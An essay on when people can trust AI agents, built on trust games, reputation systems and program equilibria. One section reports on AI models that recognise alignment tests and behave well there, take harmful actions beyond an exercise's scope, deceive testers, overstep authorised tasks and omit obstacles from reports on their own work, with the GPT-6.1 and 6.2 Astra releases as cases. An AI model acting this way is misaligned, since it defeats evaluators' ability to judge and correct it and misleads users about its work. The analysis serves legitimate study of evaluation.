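*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models such users. The users play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each check on what the other side did slightly reduces their payoff. They begin by checking every round and playing tit-for-tat. Once the other side's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, they cooperate by default and check only 25% of the time, returning to tit-for-tat if they catch a defection. The model also includes defectors that cooperate until the users stop checking every round and then always defect.

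In the trust game, a user who checks on an agent less often has less protection against cheating. If she checks a quarter of the time, an agent that starts cheating gets away with it until the next check, which takes four rounds on average. Keeping faith is worth 10/(1 − δ) to the agent, and cheating until caught is worth 15/(1 − 0.75δ). Keeping faith is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when δ is 2/3 or more, whereas a δ of 1/3 was enough when she checked every round. If she checks one round in ten, δ has to be at least 0.83.

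Relaxing can still be worthwhile, because each check lowers the user's payoff. Han and colleagues let the strategies compete in a population of 100 players who tended to copy more successful players. When mutual cooperation was worth 1 a round and pairs played about 50 rounds, the users who relaxed were the most common type as long as each check lowered their payoff by no more than about 0.3. If they checked too rarely, the waiting defectors took over when checks lowered the payoff by a moderate amount. The waiting defectors also took over when pairs played only about 20 rounds and the stakes were a thousand times higher. When pairs played more rounds, the relaxed users became common again, even at high stakes.

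Han and colleagues have no data on how people behave, and they assume that the defectors know exactly when each user will relax, which they describe as the worst case for users. Even so, their model raises doubt about how much checking lies behind a long record. A user who has dealt with an agent for 50 rounds, checking the first three and a quarter of the rest, has checked only about 15. The rule of three gives her an upper bound of about 20% on the agent's failure rate, compared with 6% if she had checked all 50.

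### Do trusters look at the temptation?

To judge how much a clean record proves, a truster needs to know what the agent could have gained by cheating. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, found that people often don't consider this.

In their first experiment, 57 students acted as trusters in 24 trust games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The payoffs changed from game to game. For 33 of the students, the experimenters hid the payoffs in on-screen boxes that opened when the student moved the mouse over them. These students skipped at least one of the two payoffs that determined the trustee's temptation in 31% of their decisions, but skipped at least one of the three that determined their own risk in only 15%. Looking took almost no effort, and they were playing for real money.

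The second experiment, run online with 74 trusters and 81 trustees, tested whether trusters understood how temptation affects trustees. Evans and Krueger measured temptation as (T − R)/T and varied it from about 0.16 to 0.60. As temptation rose, the share of trustees who kept faith fell by roughly 39 percentage points, but trusters predicted a fall of only about 23. When deciding whether to trust, they also gave their own predictions too little weight and responded much more strongly to what they themselves stood to lose. Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when the trustee is likely to defect and too little when the trustee is likely to keep faith.

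The trustees in these experiments were people, and the trusters had no record to judge them by, so the results don't show how users interpret an AI agent's history. But a user who ignores T can't distinguish a hundred clean rounds with T at 15 from a hundred with T at 60.

### Tests that a model can recognise

AI developers try to build up a record for a model before the public relies on it. They place it in invented situations where it could deceive someone or exceed its authority, and count how often it does. This lets them offer temptations that nobody would want to offer for real. But the model may recognise the test. A calculating agent that knows it is being tested has a strong reason to behave, since good conduct may get it released.

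Suppose the calculating agent from the first example recognises four tests in five and always behaves well in those. Five clean rounds at a betrayal payoff of 60 would raise the probability that the agent is steadfast from 50% to only 58%, instead of 86%.

OpenAI checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it recognizes a test. To forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave when OpenAI's own programmers used it, the company had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of their past coding tasks, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of test recognition in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%.

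In the same exercise, an automated monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Recognition that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though recognition they left out of their reasoning might. The publication Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of recognition could be higher. Transformer also quotes Apollo Research, which did not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended), because Astra recognised so many of the tests. This is a further reason to give the 20,000 clean runs less weight.

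Bad conduct in a test can be hard to interpret for the same reason. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra took harmful actions outside the scope of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges an environment to be simulated, these runs are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before overstepping their limits, so it is little protection if a model attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation.

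*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could have passed many of OpenAI's tests. If an honest model and a skilled pretender would both pass a test, then by Bayes' rule a pass doesn't change the odds between them. The tests can still catch models that misbehave openly. OpenAI partly conceded the point when it revised its report on 9 September, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

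One response is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI researchers describe such a method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, the company takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes that model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts the faults to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the company checks the forecast by counting the same faults in real conversations.

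According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tried this on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For one of them, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use. When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to their own summary. Forecasts from deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Signs that a model recognized a test were about as common in the replayed conversations as in real ones.

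Replaying the work of agents that use software tools is harder, because something has to imitate the tools. OpenAI showed a judging model pairs of original and replayed coding tasks from the Astra exercise, and the model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

Realism also limits what the method can find. Ordinary conversations contain mostly ordinary temptations, so a clean result resembles the hundred rounds at 15. If a model would betray its user only for a prize that turns up once in ten million conversations, a million replays would probably miss it. Testers can add the prize themselves, but the model may well recognise an unusually large reward for cheating as a sign that it is being tested.

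### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

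Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model as better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. This suggests a lapse of integrity more than of competence, because ignoring those limits could help the model finish the task, although some of the overstepping may have been carelessness.

Withholding the model makes sense under Bayes' rule. A steadfast agent would not have misled its testers, so even a few clear cases of deception count heavily against the model. If it recognised the tests and misbehaved anyway, we have little reason to expect it to behave better in real use, unless it treated the tests as harmless make-believe.

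A later pass would be harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same underlying model for future versions, look for the cause of the problems, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Such training might produce a model that keeps faith, or one that keeps faith only when it recognises a test, and the two could get identical scores. Testers have a better chance of telling them apart if they use situations that weren't part of the training. OpenAI has said it built some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training ended.

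OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising the tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work.

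thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models advance, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. That seems too strong. If a model recognises more of its tests, a good score becomes weaker evidence that it will keep faith, but it doesn't become evidence that it won't. The omitted obstacles are a better reason for concern, because the model left them out even though it was more likely to know that someone was checking.

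## Is an agent more trustworthy if it never weighs the temptation?

A seller offers a purchasing agent a commission for overpaying, and the agent turns it down. Its client will be less reassured if she learns that it first compared the commission with the value of her future business, because she can then conclude only that this commission was too small. People often judge one another this way. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of a colleague who answers a request to proofread a paper by asking how long it is. They built a model, the envelope game, to explain why people should care whether a partner calculates first, even when the partner acts the same either way.

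### The envelope game

In each round, an envelope hides the agent's payoff from betrayal, which is set at random. The agent decides whether to open the envelope, and then keeps faith or defects. The client sees whether the agent looked and what it did, then ends the relationship or continues it. If she continues, the chance of another round is δ.

Suppose keeping faith gives each side 10, and δ is 0.8. The envelope contains 15 in nine cases out of ten and 100 in the rest. The client loses 100 from a betrayal, compared with 5 in the first section's table.

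Suppose a client doesn't mind the agent looking and leaves only after a betrayal. Keeping faith is worth about 64 to the agent, including what it can expect to earn later. An agent that opens every envelope will therefore keep faith when it finds 15 and defect when it finds 100. In each round, the client gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 100 with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 1, so she would do better not to deal with this agent.

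She therefore leaves any agent that looks. That agent will lose her whatever it does next, so it might as well take what the envelope contains, which averages 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100 = 23.5. An agent that leaves the envelope shut and keeps faith earns 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. The table gives the expected totals, with the agent's first.

| What the agent does | Client leaves only after a betrayal | Client leaves after a look or a betrayal |
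|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps faith without looking | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Looks, but always keeps faith | 50, 50 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, and defects only at 100 | 67.9, −3.6 | 19, −1 |
| Always defects | 23.5, −100 | 23.5, −100 |

In general, an agent that doesn't look will keep faith if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large as the average betrayal payoff, while an agent that looks needs it to be at least as large as the largest payoff. Here the agent that doesn't look needs a δ of only 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the agent that looks. At a δ of 0.8, not looking remains worthwhile until the rare prize exceeds 365, whereas an agent that looks will defect for anything much above 50.

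Whether an agent looks at the temptation matters when large temptations are rare and giving in to them does the client serious harm. If the largest betrayal payoff were 40, an agent that looked would keep faith anyway. If the client lost 50 instead of 100 from a betrayal, she would still gain 4 a round on average from an agent that sometimes betrayed her, so she could put up with it.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that a client's threat to leave an agent that looks can be credible, even though she gains nothing directly by leaving one that looked and then behaved well. If there is even a small chance that agents will look, she is better off paying attention to whether they do. Mutual avoidance is still an equilibrium, as in the ordinary trust game. But when they simulated populations that gradually adopted whatever strategies earned most, many settled on keeping faith without looking, although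 nobody in them had reasoned about it. The equations used in the simulations also describe a simple form of reinforcement learning.

### When there is only one round

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) removes the repetition. The client sees whether the agent has looked and then decides whether to leave. If she leaves, both get 0. If she stays, the agent then makes its choice and the game ends.

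In one of their simulations, keeping faith gives each side 4. Defecting gives the agent 1 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, and when the agent gets 5, the client loses 10. An agent that looks at the payoff from defecting before it decides will defect whenever it sees a 5. The client's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10, or −4.4, so she leaves. An agent that doesn't look expects only 3.4 from defecting, which is less than the 4 from keeping faith, so it keeps faith and the client stays.

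This agent has made no promise and has no future dealings to protect. It keeps faith because it doesn't know which case it is in, and keeping faith has the higher average payoff. That can be true only if defecting has the lower payoff in some cases. The purchasing agent's envelope always contains more than 10, so in a single round that agent would defect without needing to look.

How often the low payoff occurs also matters. When Hilbe and colleagues raised its probability to 0.8, the simulated clients let agents look and accepted an occasional betrayal. When they cut it to 0.1, even an agent that hadn't looked would have defected, and clients left. Not looking was most useful when the cases that tempted the agent were also the ones that hurt the client most.

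Hilbe and colleagues also found a weakness in the repeated game. Its equilibrium assumes that an agent which has looked once will defect from then on, but a real one would probably still keep faith when the temptation was small. This doesn't change the client's decision in the purchasing example, because an agent that behaves well on nine orders in ten still costs her 1 a round.

### Do people trust those who don't look?

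Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea on people in two experiments with economic games. One let participants choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and the other measured how long they spent considering the cost. According to the summary in Engeler and Raihani (2024), *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, people checked the cost less often, and decided to cooperate more quickly, when others could see how they made up their minds. Those who cooperated without calculating were also more trustworthy.

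Engeler and Raihani then repeated the cost-checking experiment with about 1,300 pairs of people. One member of each pair had 10 pence and could help a stranger who had apparently lost money in a trust game. Helping would cost between nothing and the whole 10 pence, and that person could check the amount before deciding. Afterwards the pair played a trust game with each other.

78% of potential helpers checked when their partner couldn't see whether they did, compared with 69% when the partner could. Helpers who hadn't checked later returned 48.7% of the money their partners entrusted to them, and helpers who had checked returned 43.5%, so not checking was a weak sign of trustworthiness. Partners hardly used this sign. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger, at 68.3% against 62.7%,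 among the participants who had understood the instructions best.

A result from the original study also failed to replicate in the only attempt listed in FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The attempt was part of a project described in Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They repeated 26 online experiments, with much larger samples on average, and 14 held up. They retested one result from each paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to the paper's other results.

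These experiments are also a weak test of the theory, because looking should matter most when a rare temptation is enormous, and the temptation here was only 10 pence. A partner who ignores a five-point difference in how much money comes back might still avoid an agent that calculates what it would gain by emptying her bank account.

### Kuipers's case against maximisers

Kuipers takes the distrust of calculation much further. The leading AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number expressing how much the agent prefers an outcome. In principle, utility could reflect fairness or other people's welfare. But Kuipers writes that such measures are difficult to build, so in practice utility usually means the agent's own expected reward.

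Such an agent will exploit a partner's vulnerability whenever doing so raises its reward. Its partners then stop making themselves vulnerable, and cooperation ends. If everyone reasons this way, they lose even the gains that made betrayal attractive, like the two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his later essay, Kuipers blames badly formulated utility measures that leave out trust, and calls a well-formulated model a valuable tool. He adds that betrayals make people less willing to cooperate in future, so the damage can spread through a society.

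A maximiser that values its future reputation seems to answer this argument, since at a δ of 0.8 it will turn down any betrayal payoff below 50 to protect its later earnings. Kuipers finds work along these lines inadequate for real decisions because it assumes simplified interactions, such as endless repetition of a single game, and requires too much knowledge and computation.

The complaint about computation seems overstated, since an agent doesn't need to solve an infinite game to work out that cheating loses customers. The complaint about repetition is stronger. In the envelope example, concern for reputation keeps the agent honest on the nine orders in ten that are alike, but it fails on the tenth, where the client has the most to lose. It also fails on a last job, or when the betrayal is unlikely to be discovered.

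Even when reputation restrains the agent, the agent counts only its own losses. If it takes the 100, it ends up with 100 instead of 50 and the client ends up with −100 instead of 50, so the agent gains 50 while the two together lose 100. If the client's friends hear about it and stop using purchasing agents, most of the loss from that falls on them and on honest agents. Raising δ to 0.9 would prevent this betrayal, but it wouldn't make the agent care about any of these people.

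The envelope game also counts against Kuipers's claim that maximising destroys trust. Once clients can tell which agents look, an agent earns 50 by not looking and at most 23.5 by looking. A self-interested maximiser that could choose how it makes decisions, rather than choosing each act separately, would therefore choose not to calculate. Maximising destroys trust only if the agent can't commit to not calculating, or if its partners can't see that it has.

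### Can a machine show that it doesn't look?

Both versions of the envelope game assume that an agent can't look while appearing not to. This is plausible for people. Hoffman and colleagues point out that deliberation slows reactions, widens the pupils and raises the heart rate, and that people also reveal that they are deliberating through the questions they ask. Software shows no such signs unless someone designs it to, and a programmer could easily make a calculating agent answer at once.

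It is also not enough for the agent to tell its client that it doesn't look at what it could gain by betrayal. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) let some trustees tell trusters, truthfully or not, whether they had been generous in an earlier game. Those who had been mean lied about it and then cheated. Generosity was most persuasive when trusters could be sure that it had happened and that the trustee hadn't known it would matter later.

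A client can get better evidence by controlling what reaches the agent. If a filter removes offers of commission from sellers' messages, the agent can't weigh those offers, and the client can check the filter's log. But the agent might still guess that a large order would bring a large commission, and seek one.

Agents could also prove their intentions by letting others read their code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose two owners each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each program can read the other. Both owners submit this one:

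*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep faith. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs keep faith and each owner gets 10. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 0. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It needs no second round and no reputation. It would hold even if the payoff for betrayal were 1,000, because an owner can collect that payoff only when the other program keeps faith, and the other program does so only with a copy of itself.

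Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with a finite number of players and strategies. Owners can sustain much the same range of payoffs as in the folk theorem, but in a single round. The arrangement can be simpler in the trust game, because only the trustee is tempted to betray. The client needs to read the agent's program, but the agent doesn't need to read hers.

The idea predates Tennenholtz's paper. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits it to a 1988 article by Howard. Its practical weakness is that if two programs differ by a single extra space, they behave the same way but their texts don't match, so both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this kind of reason, and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts.

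*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes one such program. With a small probability, it keeps faith. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. Without that small probability, two copies would simulate each other forever. If it is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. Two copies always keep faith with each other, while an opponent that always defects can exploit the program only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.75. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulated move in place of the previous round.

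All of this depends on being able to learn what a program will do by reading or running it. But the language models behind many of today's agents are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a client could read all of those numbers without finding an instruction to keep faith.

The client could easily check whether two agents run the same network by comparing their weights. But Tennenholtz's program is safe for a copy to meet because its text contains a rule for treating copies well. Two copies of a network may have no such rule, and they may behave differently because their owners gave them different instructions. Running the network on sample cases tells her only about those cases, with all the problems of judging an agent by its past conduct. Researchers can also search the network's internal workings for signs of deception. Any signs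 they find are useful evidence, but they may fail to recognise a tendency to betray.

A short program that wraps the network and enforces a mandate, like those in the first section, can give a client firmer assurance because she can read it. But the program can block only the betrayals its author thought of. For the rest, she might ask for a stake that the agent would forfeit if it betrayed her.

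### When an agent ought to look

An agent that never looks gives up gains, and its partner may have to make up for them. If δ were 0.5 in the purchasing example, keeping faith would be worth only 20, less than the 23.5 from defecting. The client could close the gap by paying the agent another 1.75 a round out of her own 10.

The more serious problem is that an agent that avoids temptation may also miss a good reason to break an agreement. Suppose it has promised to buy heaters from a seller and won't read anything that might tempt it to withdraw. It will keep its promise even if there are reports that the heaters catch fire, because it won't have read them.

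*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off. People who differ in patience decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and observers later decide whether to trust them. Contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and raises the rest of the group's by 0.75. One time in five, hardship raises the contributor's loss to 2, so contributing does more harm than good. Observers can't reliably tell real hardship from an excuse. Under a flexible norm, they still trust people who appear to have had a good reason not to contribute, while under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

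The rigid norm gets less patient people to contribute in normal times. If two in five false excuses succeed, someone needs a δ of at least 0.25 to contribute under the rigid norm, compared with 0.42 under the flexible one. But under the rigid norm, anyone with a δ above 0.67 will also contribute in hardship, spending 2 to produce 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect flexible norms among friends and close teams, or where people can easily verify an excuse, and rigid ones among strangers. By that reasoning, a client should hold an unfamiliar agent strictly to its word, and allow exceptions when she can check the reasons for them.

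An agent might avoid some of the waste by being selective about what it ignores. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that we want politicians to think hard about casualties before they start a war, but not about their own chances of re-election. Similarly, an agent could ignore what it or its owner would gain by backing out of a deal, but still consider whether the goods are safe. This would deal with the heaters, but a calculating agent could then claim to be worried about safety whenever it found a better price elsewhere.

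Kuipers accepts that rules always have exceptions and unintended consequences. He proposes robots that respond quickly by habit or rule, examine their decisions afterwards, and slowly learn better ones. Such a robot would revise a bad rule when it faced no particular temptation, which leaves less room for excuses, but the revision would come too late for the first person the rule had harmed. An agent with time to spare could ask its client whether to make an exception, but Kuipers notes that a robot driving a car may have to decide at once.

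## How can reputation support cooperation among machines that rarely meet twice?

A client who will place only one order can't deter betrayal by threatening to take her next order elsewhere. When two parties deal only once, the deterrent has to be the loss of other parties' trust, so indirect reciprocity depends on strangers hearing how the betrayer behaved.

Suppose an agent serves a different client every week. If it betrays one, each later client hears of it with probability q and, if so, stays away. The condition for keeping faith is the same as with a single client who notices only a fraction q of betrayals, except that δ now depends on the chance of meeting any further client, which is high for a busy agent. At a δ of 0.95, the agent has no reason to commit a betrayal worth 15 if 3% of later clients would hear of it. For a betrayal worth 100, 47% would have to hear of it.

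### Image scoring

Clients in the trust game lose nothing by avoiding a bad agent. The problem is harder when machines need help from one another, because each must also decide how to treat those with bad reputations. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this with a game in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. A donor's image score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. Other players use this score to decide whether to help it.

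In a simpler version, a player's reputation is good if it helped the last time it could, and bad if it refused. Imagine delivery robots that meet in doorways. A robot that waits loses 5 seconds and saves a heavily loaded one 20. Each robot is as likely to be the one that could wait as the one that needs to pass, so after refusing to wait it will need help once, on average, before its next chance to restore its reputation. If the robot it meets then knows about the refusal with probability q, it expects to lose 20q seconds. Refusing saved it 5, so waiting pays if q is above one quarter. In general, cooperation can last only if

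**q > c/b.**

Reputation can support cooperation only if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation (q) exceeds the ratio of the cost of helping (c) to the benefit of being helped (b). The robots must also stay in service long enough for a reputation to matter. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is three if the benefit is four times the cost and the robots know half of the reputations.

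Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations in which successful players left more offspring. In one run, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation, so the same two rarely met again. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher.

Cooperation was harder to sustain in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100. A fleet of thousands of robots would therefore need some way to spread news of each encounter beyond the few robots nearby.

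The exact threshold depends on the model. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputation and helpfulness vary by degrees and finds that incomplete information mainly affects how a population converges, not the overall conclusion about stability.

### When punishing a cheat looks like cheating

Image scoring lowers a robot's score for refusing to wait for a known cheat, just as it would for refusing to wait for an honest robot. Nowak and Sigmund noticed this flaw themselves.

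In the doorway example, refusing to help a cheat saves 5 seconds and leads to an expected loss of 20q, just as refusing an honest robot does. If q is high enough to make helping honest robots worthwhile, helping cheats is worthwhile too. Self-interested robots would then help everyone, and cheating would go unpunished. Mistakes make matters worse. If a flat battery stops one robot from waiting, a second refuses to help it, a third refuses to help the second, and one accident gives several robots bad reputations.

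Image scoring raises an agent's reputation when it helps another agent and lowers it when it refuses. Most theorists have concluded that this can't keep cooperation stable, according to *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012), although laboratory experiments suggest that people use it. The paper also finds that image scoring can work if reputations have three levels instead of two. In a simulation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learning agents moved from always defecting to helping recipients with good scores. But the researchers had fixed the agents to refuse anyone with a bad score, so the agents never had to learn to refuse, which image scoring discourages.

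The economist Robert Sugden had already described a different rule, called standing, in 1986. Under standing, a donor loses its good reputation by refusing to help a good recipient, but not by refusing to help a bad one. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) credits Panchanathan and Boyd with showing that standing can resist invasion by other strategies when players make errors, while image scoring can't.

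Standing is one of many possible norms. Each norm combines a rule for how observers judge donors with a rule for when donors should help. The judging rule covers eight situations, which depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation, and whether the donor helped. The helping rule covers four, which depend only on the two reputations. With two options in each situation, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched them in the 2000s for norms that keep cooperation stable, and found eight, now known as the leading eight. The table shows the donor's resulting reputation under these norms.

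| Donor before | Recipient | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

The three open entries can be filled in eight ways, which gives the eight norms. All of them let a good robot punish a cheat by refusing to help it, without losing its own good reputation. They also let a robot with a bad reputation regain a good one by helping a good robot.

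### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their model, each player keeps its own list of reputations, fails to see some encounters, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or the reverse.

Suppose robot A has wrongly recorded robot C as a cheat and refuses to wait for it. A is following the norm, given its records. But robot D, which has C on record as honest, sees the refusal and marks A as bad. Robot E made the same mistake about C as A did, so it approves of the refusal. D and E now disagree about A, so they will also disagree about the next robot that refuses A. One mistake can affect the reputations of robots that had nothing to do with it.

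Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which players tended to copy more successful players. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Players saw 90% of encounters and misread 5% of what they saw. Followers of each of the eight norms competed with players who always helped and players who never did. Four of the norms had shares below 1%. Another had a share of 50%, but its followers ended up thinking everyone was bad and so never helped.

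Stern judging, which had done especially well when information was public, was among the norms that collapsed. Under this norm, anyone who helps a bad player becomes bad, and anyone who refuses to help one becomes good. When information was private, its followers' opinions of others became random. Simple standing failed because its followers approve when one bad player refuses to help another, so players who never helped anyone could gain a good reputation. In a mixed population, its followers considered 31% of these players good.

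Consistent standing was the most successful, with a share of 89%. Unlike stern judging, it lets a bad donor regain a good reputation by helping another bad player. Even so, the cooperation rate in these populations rarely rose above 65%.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes reputations on a numerical scale as one remedy. Another remedy is to make everyone use the same information. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework in effect has a central authority that records everyone's actions and assigns reputations. The operator of an online marketplace can easily provide such an authority, which people in a village lack.

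### Choosing a partner

In a marketplace, a client picks the most trustworthy agent available, so she rarely has to refuse anyone. The other agents lose the work, but she has done nothing that looks like cheating.

*Limited-Trust in Social Network Games* (Murray, Garg and Nagi, 2021) models this kind of competition. Each agent has a trust level, which is the most it will give up in one interaction to raise the pair's combined payoff. In the paper's example, each of seven agents in a network invites two of its neighbours to play in every round. If all trust levels are zero, agents choose among their neighbours at random, and agent 7 expects 2.8 invitations a round. If agent 7 alone raises its trust level to 0.01, all four of its neighbours invite it, and its average payoff rises from 14.3 to 18.0.

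This overstates how much a little generosity can earn. A concession of 0.01 wins every invitation only because the candidates are otherwise identical and their trust levels are known exactly. In a real market, errors in the reputations would hide such a small difference. The average payoff across the network also stayed at about 12.01, so agent 7 gained almost entirely by taking business from others. When all seven agents had a trust level of 2, the average rose to 13.7, and everyone was better off than when all were selfish.

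Murray and colleagues also let agents adjust their trust levels. Many became highly trustworthy, and most or all did when agents had to learn about their neighbours from past dealings. But when partnerships were plentiful, agents became less trustworthy because a selfish agent could still find enough work. Competition for partners therefore encourages honesty most when only good partners have other choices.

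### The beta score

To choose between agents she has never dealt with, a client needs some summary of their records. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one with a basis in statistics:

**score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).**

An agent with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10, or 80%. An agent with no ratings scores 50%, and one with a single good rating scores 67%. The formula initially treats every rate of good conduct between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. The result is a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each rate is, and the score is its average. The system combines ratings from several clients by adding them up. A partly satisfied client can split her rating between good and bad.

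The formula treats every deal as having the same chance of going wrong, which doesn't suit an agent that responds to temptation.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a fraud of this kind on eBay. Three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805, and the buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and rating each other favourably.

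### Ninety-nine small deals and one large one

Suppose an agent completes 99 honest deals worth 1 each, then cheats on one worth 1,000. Its beta score, which counts every deal equally, is 100/102, or 98%. But it dealt honestly with only 99 of the 1,099 in value entrusted to it, or 9%.

Jøsang and Ismail allow for this by weighting each rating in proportion to the value of the deal. They also suggest giving older ratings less weight, because an agent's behaviour can change. The table shows the beta formula applied in all three ways. In the last column, each rating loses a tenth of its weight with every new deal.

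| Record so far | Every deal counts equally | Weighted by value | Weighted by recency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99 honest deals worth 1 | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| … then a betrayal worth 1,000 | 98% | 9% | 83% |
| … then 20 honest deals worth 1 | 98% | 11% | 91% |
| … then a false report of an honest deal worth 10,000 | 98% | 91% | 91% |

If deals are weighted by value, the agent would need almost 9,000 more honest deals worth 1 to bring its score back to 90% after the betrayal. This deters an agent that expects to need its reputation afterwards. But the value-weighted score was 99% just before the betrayal, so the victim would have had no warning from it. She would have learned more from the size of the largest deal the agent had handled honestly, which was 1.

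*AgentValve* (2026) argues that software that buys on its own may risk any amount if it turns a score directly into a decision to pay, because nothing in the score limits the loss. The paper proposes that agents extend limited capacities to one another, much as a bank sets a credit limit. A client that capped its risk at ten times the largest deal an agent had completed honestly would have risked 10 here instead of 1,000.

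A deal's value is also an imperfect measure of the temptation to cheat. If a client pays 10,000 only after checking the goods, the agent has little chance to cheat, so completing the deal is weak evidence that it would resist temptation. Weighting each deal by the amount the agent could have taken would be better, though a marketplace may find that hard to measure.

Giving recent deals more weight helps when an owner has just updated an agent's software and its old record no longer describes it. But it also helps an agent hide a betrayal. After 20 trivial deals, the agent in the table has almost recovered its former score. An agent that knows the weighting could cheat, do a few weeks of trivial honest work, and cheat again.

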